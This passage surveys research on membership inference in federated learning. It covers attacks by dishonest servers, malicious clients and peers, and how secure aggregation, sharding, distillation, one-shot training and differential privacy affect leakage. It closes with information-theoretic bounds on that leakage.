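A dishonest server does not have to send a useful model. In *Perfectly Accurate Membership Inference by a Dishonest Central Server in Federated Learning*, Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2022) constructed models in which certain parameters change noticeably only if the client trains on one chosen picture. The server sent such a model to a client once and read the reply. In the main experiments, on four image datasets and with up to 8,192 pictures per client, the attack was always correct. The occasional errors in exploratory runs came from duplicate or nearly identical pictures. CIFAR100's training set contains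 14 exact duplicates.

This attack does not rely on overfitting. Other clients' data offer no protection, because the server reads the client's reply before averaging it with the others. Pichler and colleagues imagine a phone manufacturer that helps the police find out which customer has a particular photograph.

A client could notice the attack by testing each incoming model on its own records, since the altered model is useless for its supposed task and most of its weights are zero. Pichler and colleagues expect that a server could disguise the alteration, which would lead to an arms race with the clients' checks. They also point out that the same company often runs the server and supplies the client's software, so it would control those checks. Clients can add noise to their replies without detecting the attack, but Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretically Unmasking Inference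 Attacks Against LDP-Protected Clients in Federated Vision Models*, found that the noise needed to stop attacks on two common types of network layer made image models much less useful.

Mo and colleagues studied malicious clients instead. In their attack, FedPoisonMIA, the attacker combines the harmful part of its update with ordinary training, so that the update's direction is no more unusual than those of the honest clients' updates. The main results assume that the attacker sees every honest client's update, although clients normally don't see each other's updates. When the attacker knew only the malicious clients' updates, its accuracy on Texas100, with FedAvg and similar data at every client, fell from 89.7% to 84.3%, still far above the 58.7% that a passive attacker achieved in the same experiment.

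Dilution also limits active clients. When Mo and colleagues kept one malicious client and increased the total from 8 to 30, the attack became less accurate because the malicious update made up a smaller part of the average. When 3 of 10 clients were malicious, the attack was almost always right.

Mo and colleagues propose a defence in which the server calculates the average angle between each update and the others, then discards the updates with the largest averages. The table shows how this check affected FedPoisonMIA when clients had similar data.

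| Dataset | FedAvg | With the angle check |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.3% | 71.3% |
| STL10 | 90.0% | 82.7% |
| Texas100 | 89.7% | 80.3% |
| FER2013 | 93.3% | 78.6% |

The check helps, but the attack still performs well above chance. Mo and colleagues also prove that the angles of the remaining updates stay close to their expected value on average, but this does not limit what those updates reveal about membership. The check could discard an honest hospital's update if that hospital's patients are unusual. It also needs access to individual updates, which secure aggregation hides.

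### Federations without a server

Some federations have no server. Instead, each client trains a model, exchanges it with a few neighbours and averages the models it receives with its own. Over many rounds, information from every client spreads through the network. Removing the server removes an observer who sees everybody's updates, but each client shows its individual model to its neighbours.

Pasquini, Raynal and Troncoso (2022), in *On the (In)security of Peer-to-Peer Decentralized Machine Learning*, found that a passive participant could infer membership more accurately in a federation without a server than in one with a server. They compared the two on three image datasets, keeping the network design, the number of clients and the random division of the data the same. Clients took one training step per round in both cases, so a serverless federation in which every client is connected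 to every other would be equivalent to FedAvg.

They give two reasons. A participant sees its neighbours' individual models, as a FedAvg server would, and averaging among neighbours dilutes records less evenly. In a chain of five clients, the fifth client's update has a weight of only 1/54 when it reaches the first client, whose model therefore depends mostly on its own data and its neighbour's.

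A calculation with plain averages shows both effects. Suppose 64 clients have 1,000 patients each, and in the serverless version each client has four neighbours. The table uses the leakage formula to show leakage after one round for a typical patient with 1,000 measurements.

| Published average | Leakage score | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One client's own average | 1 | 69.1% |
| The average of that client and its four neighbours | 0.2 | 58.8% |
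| The average of all 64 clients | 0.016 | 52.5% |

In FedAvg, participants see only the final average across clients, but the server sees the individual average from each of the 64 clients. In the serverless version, each participant directly sees the individual averages of at most four neighbours. Which arrangement is safer therefore depends partly on whether the clients trust the server more than they trust one another.

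Giving each client more neighbours would dilute its records more evenly but expose its model to more participants. Pasquini and colleagues conclude that the available protections conflict in this way, and that a federation without a server can at best match the privacy of one with a server.

Other researchers disagree. *Re-Evaluating Privacy in Centralized and Decentralized Learning* (2024) compares federations with and without a server by mutual information, a measure of how much an observation reveals about the data, and accounts for design choices such as secure aggregation. Touat, Nicolas and colleagues (2024) report in *Exposing the Vulnerability of Decentralized Learning to Membership Inference Attacks* that this comparison found federations with a server to be less private.

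Some of the disagreement comes from the training method. *From Centralized to Decentralized Federated Learning* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes methods that alternate between local training and averaging from those that treat the whole federation as one optimisation problem. In the second kind, clients must make their models agree with their neighbours' models, and they exchange auxiliary variables that combine their current parameters with earlier messages. According to an information-theoretic analysis cited in the survey, these methods can leak less than a federation with a server. That would not contradict the measurements of Pasquini and colleagues, who tested ordinary averaging. The survey finds that few studies of serverless federations have used the second kind of method.

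Touat and colleagues examined how the pattern of exchanges affects leakage when clients do use averaging. Their observer sees every client's model at regular intervals and sets its threshold using the target's own training data, which gives an upper limit for that kind of test. They found that leakage depends heavily on how well the models mix. When each client had only two neighbours, changing the neighbours over time clearly reduced the attack's success. In a densely connected network, the models already mixed well, so changing the neighbours made little difference.

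The method of averaging also mattered. In the standard procedure, a client averages its model equally with each model that arrives, trains again straight away, and later sends the result to one random neighbour. In the alternative, the client collects the incoming models, averages them all with its own, trains once and sends the result to every neighbour. So a client that has received five models gives its own model a weight of one sixth instead of one half. The alternative resisted attacks better but required more communication. It also shows each client's model to more participants, a drawback that the experiment could not measure because the observer already saw every model.

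## What happens to leakage when an exposure is removed

A protection can help test what causes leakage. If it hides one thing from the attacker and leaves the trained model unchanged, any fall in the attack's success must come from hiding that thing. Cryptographic protections come close to this because they limit who can read a message without changing what the clients learn. Adding noise changes the model, so an attack may then fail only because the model has learned less.

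### Hiding each client's update

Secure aggregation shows the server only the sum of the clients' updates. Faes, van den Berg and Amir Haeri (2026), in *Privacy-preserving federated tensor decomposition of single-cell immune data*, measured its effect on a method much simpler than FedAvg. Each institution finds the ten directions in which its donors' gene activity varies most, and a coordinator merges these summaries in a single exchange. The main dataset covers 261 people with up to 16,500 measurements each.

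The attacker measures how far a donor's record lies from the directions it can see. Records that helped determine those directions tend to lie closer to them. The attack's AUC was 0.91 when the attacker saw each institution's summary, and fell to 0.61 when secure aggregation limited it to the merged result.

The merged result is the same with and without the protection, so the protection did not reduce accuracy, and the fall in AUC shows that exposing individual summaries causes some of the leakage. The merged result is also almost identical to a central analysis of the pooled data, so this attack would achieve an AUC of roughly 0.61 against a centralised release. The rest of the leakage is specific to the federated exchange. The size of the effect may be quite different for neural networks, which train over many rounds.

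An older experiment, in *Communication-Computation Efficient Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2020), tested an attacker who sees only the masked message that one client sends. On CIFAR-10, masking reduced the attack's precision (the share of flagged records that really were members) from 70.4% to 49.8%. This result confirms only that the masks work, since they are designed to make any single message look like noise. A real server also receives the sum of the clients' updates, which this attacker did not use.

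Secure aggregation hides nothing from the other clients, who still receive the global model. *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (2022), which describes a federation of pharmaceutical companies, acknowledges that a participant can still discover that one of the others trained on a particular sample. The participant cannot tell which company did, as long as all of them take part in every round.

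That condition matters because an observer can compare rounds with different participants. The cosine test uses the inner product, or overlap, of an update and a scan's gradient. The overlap with a sum of updates is the sum of the separate overlaps. Suppose it is 0.3 when hospitals A and B take part, 1.0 when A and D do, and 0.9 when B and D do. Solving the three equations gives 0.2 for A, 0.1 for B and 0.8 for D, which suggests that the scan came from D.

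In practice, overlaps change from round to round, so the observer gets only estimates. *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2023) reports that separating a few linear features of the updates gives more accurate membership inference than separating the whole updates.

### Why a sum can hide so little

Ngo, Östman and colleagues (2024) found that secure aggregation gives weak privacy within a single round when updates have many dimensions, although many researchers assume the privacy is strong. In *Secure Aggregation Is Not Private Against Membership Inference Attacks*, they treated the other clients' updates as the noise that hides one client's update in the sum. They judged the protection by the standard of local differential privacy, which is based on how well an observer can tell which of two possible messages a client sent.

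A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose an update consists of $d$ independent numbers that vary equally from client to client, and the server wants to know which of two unrelated updates hospital D sent. Adding $K-1$ other updates multiplies the noise in each number by $\sqrt{K-1}$, but the server can combine the evidence from all $d$ numbers. The two possibilities are then

$$\sqrt{\frac{2d}{K-1}}$$

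standard deviations apart. With a million numbers and 1,000 other clients, the separation is about 45, so the server can be almost certain which update D sent.

Detecting one record is harder, because D's updates with and without a given patient are nearly the same. In a single training step, the leakage score of a typical record is the number of independent directions in the gradients divided by the number of records in the sum. The table gives the best possible accuracy, calculated from the formula for averages.

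| Independent directions | D's own update (1,000 patients) | Sum of the four hospitals (10,000) | Sum of 1,000 such clients (1 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 69.1% | 56.3% | 50.6% |
| 10,000 | 94.3% | 69.1% | 52.0% |
| 1,000,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 69.1% |

Summing the updates of four hospitals protects nobody when the updates have a million independent directions, but it helps a lot when they have 10,000. These figures are upper limits, because real gradients have fewer independent directions than parameters and a real server has to estimate what the sum would look like without the record. They also explain how secure aggregation could work well in one experiment and badly in another. Ngo and colleagues conclude that federated learning needs further protection, such as added noise.

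All of this assumes that the server follows the protocol. Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese (2021) showed in *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* that a malicious server can get around secure aggregation no matter how many clients take part.

### Splitting each update among several observers

Another way to hide an update is to split it among several aggregators. *ERIS* (Fenoglio, Polverino and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system in which some clients act as aggregators. Every client divides its update into non-overlapping shards and sends each shard to a different aggregator, which averages the shards it receives. The clients then reassemble the averaged shards. This gives the same global model that a single server would have computed, but no aggregator sees a whole update.

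In one reference case in the experiments, the attacker sees no updates and attacks only the final global model. The table shows attack accuracy.

| Task and model | Whole updates | One shard of each update | Final model only |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries, GPT-Neo | 97.9% | 70.6% | 60.5% |
| Film reviews, DistilBERT | 68.2% | 57.4% | 55.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-9 | 68.5% | 63.0% | 58.9% |
| MNIST digits, LeNet-5 | 65.1% | 56.1% | 55.2% |

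Hiding the updates removed about half to four fifths of the attack's advantage over random guessing. On each task, the models' performance in the three cases differed by less than 0.4 points, so neither overfitting nor lost accuracy can explain the fall.

The first two columns give the attack's accuracy in its best round, while the last column gives its accuracy in the final round. Some of the difference may therefore come from being able to choose the round. Each client also had only 4 to 128 training examples, and the CIFAR-10 model was only 35% accurate. Updates computed from thousands of records would probably reveal less about each one.

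The middle column shows that an update is highly redundant. On CIFAR-10, each of the 50 aggregators saw about a fiftieth of every update. If all the numbers in an update gave independent evidence of equal strength, seeing a fiftieth of them would lower the attack's accuracy from 68.5% to about 53%, but it fell only to 63.0%. The attacker got 58.9% from the global model alone, so the small piece of the update evidently added to that.

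Aggregators that collude can reassemble more of each update, and Fenoglio and colleagues found that leakage rises with the number of colluding aggregators. Clients could use secure aggregation within each shard so that colluding aggregators would learn only sums, but this would require more computation.

### Sharing predictions instead of parameters

In federated distillation methods such as FedMD, clients send predictions on public examples instead of model parameters. The server chooses the examples and combines the predictions, and the clients train their own models to match the result. In *Unveiling Client Privacy Leakage from Public Dataset Usage in Federated Distillation*, Shi, Ouyang and Wang (2025) attacked three versions of federated distillation, each with ten clients.

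The server adds the record it is testing to the public examples, so every client returns a prediction on it. This gives the server black-box access to each client's model just after local training. One attack uses the other clients as a comparison group, as *FedMIA* does. A second attack compares the target client's model with 32 imitations, which the server trains on that model's predictions for other public examples. The imitations behave like the original on most records but are less confident on some of its private training records.

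The table shows the share of members each attack found at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The clients had similar label mixes (α = 10) and used DS-FL, one of the three methods.

| Data | Compared with other clients | Compared with imitations |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 6.4% | 19.4% |
| CINIC-10 photographs | 1.8% | 4.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST clothes | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| Shopping records | 0.7% | 1.3% |

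The CIFAR-10 result shows that a server can identify many members without seeing any parameters. How much hiding the parameters reduced leakage is unknown, because Shi, Ouyang and Wang did not run a white-box attack on the same models. They compared their results with published attacks on ordinary federated learning, which used different models and often different data.

Two further results suggest that the local models' fit to their own data contributes to leakage. On CIFAR-10 with moderate label skew, increasing local training from two passes per round to six raised the share of members found at a false positive rate of 1% from 8.1% to 15.4%. Also on CIFAR-10, the attack that uses imitations found 3.7% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1% when label skew was severe (α = 0.1), compared with 19.4% when α was 10. Shi, Ouyang and Wang explain that a model trained mostly on a few classes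 is confident about any record from those classes, including non-members.

In another test, the client refused to answer queries about its own training records. With direct answers, the attack that compares clients found 20% to 22% of members on CIFAR-10 at a false positive rate of 1%. Without them, the server had to use an imitation of the client's model or query slightly altered copies of the record, and it found only 4% to 5%. Most of this attack's success therefore depended on the client's direct answer about the record. A client would also need to refuse some other queries, because refusing only those about its training records would reveal their membership.

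### Exchanging only once

One-shot federated learning removes the repeated rounds. *HE-OFT* (Kanpak, Sav and Küpçü, 2026) motivates its version by citing how much an attacker gains from combining many rounds. The figures it cites match those for the loss test on AlexNet in *FedMIA*.

In a system published in October 2026, every client starts from the same public model, which stays fixed. Each client trains an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that it keeps to itself, and a "head", the final layer that turns features into class scores. The client encrypts the change in its head and uploads it once. The server combines the encrypted changes without being able to read them, and anyone who queries the result receives only a predicted label. The system removes the exposure from individual updates, shared parameters and repeated training rounds all at once.

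Kanpak and colleagues tested how much the combined head would reveal by giving an attacker the decrypted version and running LiRA. For each setting, they simulated 64 federations in which every client trained on half of its examples. On three text tasks, the average AUC was between 0.49 and 0.53, and the attack found 0.8% to 2.3% of members at a false positive rate of 1%.

The attack was close to guessing even without encryption, so encryption cannot explain the low leakage in this test. A more likely reason is that the head, a single linear layer trained for only 200 steps, can memorise little. When the researchers also combined and disclosed the adapters, the AUC rose to 0.58 on Banking77, a set of customer queries. It was 0.69 on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs, but they did not attack the head alone on that dataset, so only Banking77 allows a direct comparison.

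Both versions exchange parameters only once. The experiment therefore suggests that sharing fewer trained parameters reduces leakage, but it cannot show how much the single round contributes. Measuring that contribution would require the same clients to train the same head over many rounds, with the same total number of steps.

The choice of non-members can easily make results misleading. In the same study, guessing "member" whenever the head classified a Banking77 record correctly gave an AUC of 0.72. Each client had set aside at least one example of every class it held, so the non-members included more examples of rare classes, which are harder to classify. LiRA avoids this problem by comparing each record with its own results in the simulated federations.

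The system was 61% to 79% accurate across five tasks, or 85% to 96% as accurate as the disclosed model. Models trained centrally on the pooled data were 89% to 99% accurate. On four of the tasks, the disclosed one-shot model already had most of this accuracy gap, so most of the gap came from dividing the data and merging once rather than from withholding the model. The encryption is slow, taking 7 to 29 minutes to produce a single answer on one processor core.

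### Limiting each record's influence

Clipping and noise limit each record's influence on the model, but they also make the model learn less, so most experiments that use differential privacy are hard to interpret.

Shi, Ouyang and Wang tested this on CIFAR-10 in their distillation experiments. The table shows the models' average accuracy and the share of members found at a false positive rate of 1%, where random guessing would find 1%.

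| Noise multiplier | ε | Model accuracy | Members found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No guarantee | 59.1% | 15.8% |
| 0.1 | Over 10,000 | 48.7% | 2.9% |
| 0.3 | Over 5,000 | 41.3% | 2.1% |
| 0.5 | Over 2,000 | 28.5% | 1.5% |
| 1.0 | 231 | 21.3% | 1.3% |

Most of the fall in the attack's success came with the smallest amount of noise, at a value of ε that guarantees almost no privacy. The models also lost ten points of accuracy at that step. The attack may have failed because individual records had less influence, because the models overfitted less, or because it was not designed for noisy models.

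Fenoglio and colleagues found an even clearer case of a model that leaked little about membership because it had barely learned its task. With noise at ε = 10, the attack on the film-review model was 50.6% accurate, but the model was only 54.0% accurate at telling positive reviews from negative ones.

NIST's 2025 exercise tested three privacy levels on one task, predicting soybean seed colour from 125,767 gene variants. As *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning* describes, four clients each trained a model, and the attacker was a server colluding with one of them. The attacker could query the clients' models but not inspect their parameters. For each of 73 test records, it had to name the client that had trained on the record or answer "none". Random answers would be right about 26% of the time, rather than the usual 50%.

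The attack that scored highest without noise combined seven simple membership tests with the model's loss. It was right 53.4% of the time (39 records) without noise, 38.4% (28 records) at ε = 200 and 24.7% (18 records) at ε = 10. With so few records, the fall from 39 to 28 could be due to chance, but the fall from 39 to 18 probably isn't.

The study then examined one client in more detail, using 13 members and 103 non-members. It compared the combined attack with a simplified version of LiRA without shadow models. The table shows how many members each attack found with at most one false alarm.

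| Privacy level | Combined attack | Simplified LiRA |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 6 of 13 | 12 of 13 |
| ε = 200 | 4 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| ε = 10 | 0 of 13 | 0 of 13 |

At ε = 200, the number of members found by the simplified LiRA fell from 12 to none, but the combined attack still found four. Testing with only the simplified LiRA would therefore have missed the remaining leak. Neither attack found any members at ε = 10, but a stronger attack might.

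Adding noise for differential privacy reduced accuracy in separate simulations of federated training with the same model designs. Without noise, the global model reached about 93% accuracy. At ε = 200 it reached 80% to 85%, depending on the amount of local training. At ε = 10 it reached between 16% and 47%, compared with about 25% for guessing. Noise at that level largely prevented the model from learning the task, so the failed attacks cannot show that differential privacy would protect a useful model.

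The models with noise also used a different optimiser and a different way of rescaling the values inside the network. Isolating the effect of the noise would require a third model with these two changes but no noise or clipping. A further control would be an unprotected model whose training stopped at 83% accuracy. If the attack also did badly on that model, much of the protection at ε = 200 would come from the model having learned less.

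The accuracy lost to differential privacy depends on how much the clients still have to learn. Kanpak and colleagues cite FedAUXfdp, a one-shot method that starts from a pretrained model. On CIFAR-10 it lost 0.6 percentage points of accuracy at ε = 1 but 62.6 points at ε = 0.01.

### When only some clients defend themselves

Most studies assume that every client uses the same protection. Bai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *United We Defend*, studied a federation in which only some clients use a defence. They found that the defence can make a client's training records easier to distinguish from those of undefended clients, even though it makes them hard to distinguish from records that no client held.

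This probably happens because the undefended clients keep fitting their own records closely and pass some of that fit on to the global model, while the defended client's records have a higher loss. An attacker who knows that a record belongs to one of the clients could use this difference to work out which one.

CoFedMID is a defence that a group of clients carries out together. Each client trains on only some classes in a given round, so it uses each record less often, while the group as a whole still covers every class. Clients bring back some omitted records if these are especially useful to the model. They also add noise that cancels out within the group.

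In the example from the first section, hospitals C and D sent 1.10 and 0.60 for one parameter, with weights of 0.2 and 0.1. If C subtracts 0.15 from its value and D adds 0.30, the server receives 0.95 and 0.90, but the weighted changes cancel and the weighted average is still 1.03. Like secure aggregation, this disguises the individual values without changing the global model.

Bai, Liu and colleagues report that CoFedMID made seven attacks that follow records over many rounds much less successful on three datasets, with only a small loss of accuracy. This result does not show which change reduced the attacks' success, because the defence alters how often clients use each record, how closely their models fit it and how clearly the server can observe their updates. Testing the cancelling noise alone would come closest to isolating the effect of exposing individual updates, because clients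 would still train on all their records and the global model would stay the same.

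## What theory can and cannot explain

Theory gives the best attacker's exact success rate against a plain average, but nobody has a comparable result for a neural network trained with FedAvg. Most existing theorems either bound only what the combined model reveals or depend on added noise, which ordinary FedAvg lacks. Bai and colleagues call for both a theoretical and an empirical explanation of why federated models leak.

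### The quantity to predict

Let $O$ stand for everything an attacker observes, such as the final model or all of hospital D's updates. $O$ has one probability distribution, $P_1$, if D trained on a particular patient's record, and another, $P_0$, if a random patient from the same population took that patient's place. The best possible membership advantage is

$$\text{Adv}^* = \max_A\,\big[P_1(O\in A) - P_0(O\in A)\big],$$

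where $A$ is the set of observations that lead the attacker to guess "member". The two probabilities are then the true and false positive rates.

A full theory would express this advantage in terms of the number of records D has, the differences between hospitals, the number of hospitals, the local steps per round, the number of rounds and the contents of $O$. For a single plain average, the advantage is $2\Phi(\sqrt{m}/2)-1$, where $m$ is the leakage score. *Some Targets Are Harder to Identify than Others* also derives the effects of added noise and subsampling.

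### Hiding a record among other clients' records

*Information-Theoretic Bounds on the Generalization Error and Privacy Leakage in Federated Learning* (Yagli, Dytso and Poor, 2020) measures how much the combined model reveals about one of a client's records to an attacker who already knows that client's other records. It measures this leakage by mutual information, the amount by which seeing one thing reduces uncertainty about another.

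In their main example, $K$ clients each hold $n$ records of $d$ independent, normally distributed measurements. Each client sends its average and the server averages the averages. The attacker can subtract the $n-1$ records it knows, which leaves the unknown record plus the sum of the other clients' $n(K-1)$ records. The other records act as noise with $n(K-1)$ times the variance of the one the attacker wants. The standard formula for a normally distributed signal in normally distributed noise then gives

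$$\text{leakage} = \frac{d}{2}\ln\left(1+\frac{1}{n(K-1)}\right).$$

With the natural logarithm, the units are nats, and one bit is 0.69 nats. Pinsker's inequality implies that the best attacker's advantage in membership inference, averaged over records, is at most the square root of half the leakage. The table applies both formulas to hospitals with 1,000 patients each and 1,000 measurements per patient. The last column, calculated from the leakage score, gives the best advantage against a typical patient for an attacker with the same knowledge.

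| Hospitals | Leakage (nats) | Limit on average advantage | Best advantage, typical patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 0.056 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

In the formula, leakage falls as the number of users grows, so each patient is better hidden when more hospitals take part. (One sentence in the paper has leakage increasing with the number of users, but that is a slip.) This fits the experiment in which Nasr and colleagues' passive client did worse in larger groups, but not Zhu and colleagues' finding that a server's attack improved as clients joined.

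The server is an exception because the formula covers only the combined average. If the server's operator also receives D's exact average and knows the records of 999 of D's 1,000 patients, they can calculate the last record exactly. By this measure, the leakage is then infinite, however many other hospitals take part.

Leakage is also infinite in Yagli and colleagues' centralised example, because one party publishes the exact average of its $n$ records. Yet the generalisation gap is only $2\sigma^2 d/n$, where $d$ is the number of measurements per record and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of each measurement. For a million patients with 1,000 measurements each and a variance of 1, the gap is 0.002, compared with losses of about 1,000.

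That result depends on an attacker who knows all the other records. Against an attacker who knows less, D's other patients still make each patient harder to detect, which is why the best attack on D's average was right only 69.1% of the time for a typical patient. The assumption also removes the effect of a small local dataset. In the four-hospital federation, a patient of hospital A has 6,000 unknown records around them and a patient of D has 9,000, so the formula gives leakages of 0.083 and 0.056 nats. By this measure A's patients are more exposed than D's, but a server without that knowledge would find the reverse in the individual averages.

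Other work has extended the basic result to model updates. *How Much Privacy Does Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation Guarantee?* (2022) puts an upper bound on what a summed update reveals about a client's whole dataset. With FedSGD, this bound falls in proportion to the number of clients. *FedAttr* (2026) gives a bound with the same logarithm for a noisy estimate of one client's update. In that bound, $d$ counts only the directions in which updates effectively vary.

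Repeated rounds are harder to explain. In Yagli and colleagues' version of the theory for federated learning, clients train on fresh records every round, so it cannot account for what an attacker gains by seeing the same records used many times. Even with fresh records and plain averages, they could not find a formula for the leakage and plotted it instead.

### Low leakage implies a small gap, but not the reverse

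*Generalization in Federated Learning* (Wang, Long and Mao, 2025) uses conditional mutual information, a measure that cannot become infinite. In the paper's hypothetical setup, patients come in pairs, and a coin flip for each pair decides whose data trains the model. Hospitals also come in pairs, and a coin flip decides which of the two takes part. Conditional mutual information measures how much the finished model reveals about the coin flips to someone who can see both members of every pair, so it can't exceed one bit per flip.

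Wang and colleagues define the generalisation gap broadly, as the loss on new patients at new hospitals minus the loss on training patients. If every loss lies between 0 and 1, and $K$ clients have $n$ records each, they prove that

$$|\text{gap}| \le \sqrt{\frac{2\,I_{\text{clients}}}{K}} + \sqrt{\frac{2\,I_{\text{records}}}{Kn}}.$$

$I_{\text{clients}}$ is the information about which clients took part, and $I_{\text{records}}$ is the information about which of their records the model trained on. When all clients draw their data from the same distribution, new clients are no different from the ones that took part, so the bound needs only $I_{\text{records}}$.

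The bound explicitly accounts for non-IID data through its client term. That term concerns whether a model trained at some hospitals will work at others, so it does not show that non-IID data makes an individual patient easier to detect.

Suppose the model reveals an average of 0.005 nats about each record's coin. The record term is then 0.1, so the model can't do much worse on new patients at the same hospitals than on its training patients. The same bound means that if the gap between training patients and new patients at the same hospitals is 0.2, the model must reveal at least 0.02 nats per record on average. A large gap therefore implies leakage, as Yeom and colleagues' theorem also shows.

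Leakage can be large even when the gap is small. If a hospital publishes an exact average, someone who holds all the pairs could in principle try every combination of coins, and normally only one would give the published result, so the average reveals every coin. Nobody could try every combination for 1,000 pairs, but mutual information doesn't depend on computing time. If the measurements are scaled to keep the loss between 0 and 1, the record term reaches its maximum of 1.18. That is useless as a limit because the gap can't exceed 1, and the real gap shrinks as the hospital adds patients.

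The difference between the two directions is even clearer when the server averages local models. For one round of training and certain losses, including squared error, Wang and colleagues bound the global model's generalisation gap by the leakage from the local models, divided by the number of clients. With ten hospitals, this division makes the bound ten times smaller, even if every local model reveals all its training records. Good performance on new patients is therefore not evidence that the server can safely see the updates. Wang and colleagues also point out that, because each client trains alone in this setting, the leakage from a local model does not in general directly measure how much clients differ.

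They tested their theory by training networks with FedAvg on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, with very uneven labels, for 300 rounds. The bounds they calculated were close to the measured gaps. To make the calculation manageable, they measured the information in the model's losses instead of its parameters. An attacker can compute the losses from the parameters but not the reverse, so these bounds do not limit what a white-box attacker could learn, let alone a server that sees the updates.

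### What differential privacy guarantees

Wang and colleagues also prove that differential privacy limits the gap. If each hospital has 1,000 patients and trains with ε = 1, the record term is at most 0.045, about a tenth of the limit on membership advantage at the same ε.

Humphries, Rafuse and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Membership Inference Attacks under Data Dependencies*, derive that limit in a few lines. Write TPR and FPR for the true and false positive rates. Differential privacy requires that any test satisfy both

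$$\text{FPR} + e^{\varepsilon}(1-\text{TPR}) \ge 1-\delta \quad\text{and}\quad (1-\text{TPR}) + e^{\varepsilon}\,\text{FPR} \ge 1-\delta.$$

Adding the two inequalities gives $(1-\text{TPR}+\text{FPR})(1+e^{\varepsilon}) \ge 2(1-\delta)$. Since advantage is TPR minus FPR, it follows that

$$\text{advantage} \le \frac{e^{\varepsilon}-1+2\delta}{e^{\varepsilon}+1}.$$

An earlier bound by Yeom and colleagues, $e^{\varepsilon}-1$, exceeds 1, the largest possible advantage, once ε is above 0.69. The table gives the new limits for a negligible δ, and its last column follows from the same two inequalities.

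| ε | Highest advantage | Highest accuracy | Most members found at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 52.5% | 0.11% |
| 1 | 0.46 | 73.1% | 0.27% |
| 8 | 0.999 | 99.97% | Over 99.9% |

At ε = 1, the guarantee looks weak if we measure accuracy, since it allows an attacker to be right almost three times in four. But it is strong against an attacker who wants few false alarms, because such an attacker can identify at most 0.27% of members. At ε = 8, the guarantee rules out almost nothing by either measure.

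A high limit does not mean that a real attack will succeed, because actual attackers usually know much less than the guarantee allows for. Lowy, Li and colleagues (2024) explain in *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large ε Defend Against Practical Membership Inference* that the guarantee covers the worst case, in which the attacker knows every record but one.

The formula also can't explain the leakage measured in undefended federations. Ordinary FedAvg adds no noise, so it generally has no finite ε and the limit on advantage is 1. The number of hospitals, their sizes and the differences between them don't appear in the formula, and can matter only through the amount of noise needed to reach a given ε.

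Theorems that guarantee an attacker some minimum success are rarer. Nguyen and colleagues prove one for clients who add noise to their own data, but it concerns a dishonest server that builds its attack into the model it sends.

### All the updates, or only the last model

A server receives something from a client in many rounds, and the guarantees for separate rounds weaken when we combine them. In the simplest calculation, the values of ε add up, so 100 rounds at ε = 0.1 give ε = 10. Annamalai (2024), in *It's Our Loss*, states a tighter rule called advanced composition. For $R$ rounds, it gives

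$$\varepsilon_{\text{total}} = \varepsilon\sqrt{2R\ln(1/\delta')} + R\,\varepsilon\,\frac{e^{\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}+1},$$

where δ′ is a small extra probability that the guarantee fails. With δ′ = 0.00001, the total for the same 100 rounds is 5.3. The limit on advantage still rises from 0.05 after one round to 0.99 after 100.

Limits on mutual information add up in a similar way. *Topology-Aware Differential Privacy in Hierarchical Federated Learning* (2025) points out that such a limit becomes uninformative once it exceeds the total uncertainty about the secret. In the guessing game, membership is a single bit, so a limit of 0.02 bits per round would be useless after 50 rounds.

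*Local Differential Privacy for Federated Learning with Fixed Memory Usage* (Behnia, Birrell and colleagues, 2025) bounds how much a client's whole sequence of updates reveals. In each round, the client clips the gradients of a random batch, averages them, adds noise and sends the result. Behnia and colleagues use the Rényi divergence, which compares two probability distributions, to measure the difference that one record makes. The divergence for the whole sequence is at most the sum of one term per round, and each term depends on the noise and on the batch size divided by the dataset size.

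For a given batch size, this theorem's bound grows faster when the dataset is smaller. Each term is roughly proportional to the square of the fraction of the data in a batch, when that fraction is small. With batches of 50, the fraction is 0.05 for hospital D and 0.005 for a client with all 10,000 patients, so D's bound grows about 100 times as fast per round. But D goes through its data in a tenth as many rounds, so its bound grows about ten times as fast per pass through the data. This is also the ratio between the leakage scores of D's average and the pooled average.

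The bound holds whatever models the server sends, even if the server is dishonest. Behnia and colleagues get this generality by taking the worst case over every model D could receive, so the bound does not depend on how many other hospitals there are or how they differ. The theorem also covers only one noisy step per message, whereas a FedAvg client takes many. We could treat every local step as if D had sent it separately, but that would ignore any information that combining the steps hides.

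An outsider with only the final model sees much less and might learn less. Suppose that in each round, swapping one patient's record shifts the global model by 0.1 standard deviations of the noise added in that round. Training also pulls the parameters towards their best values, so each round removes 10% of the shift and noise left from earlier rounds. The table shows the best attacker's advantage.

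| Rounds | Every global model seen | Last model only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 100 | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| 1,000 | 0.89 | 0.17 |

The advantage against the last model levels off because the traces of early rounds fade. If they did not fade, the shift after $R$ rounds would be $R$ times as large, while the noise would grow only by a factor of $\sqrt{R}$. The advantage would then not level off, and the last model would reveal exactly as much as the whole series.

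The main question is therefore whether real networks forget in this way during training. Chien and Li (2024), in *Convergent Privacy Loss of Noisy-SGD without Convexity and Smoothness*, prove that the bound for the last model levels off for a wide class of losses, including ones with many separate minima. They assume that the gradient doesn't change too abruptly with the parameters and that the parameters stay within a bounded region. The boundary prevents a small shift from accumulating forever.

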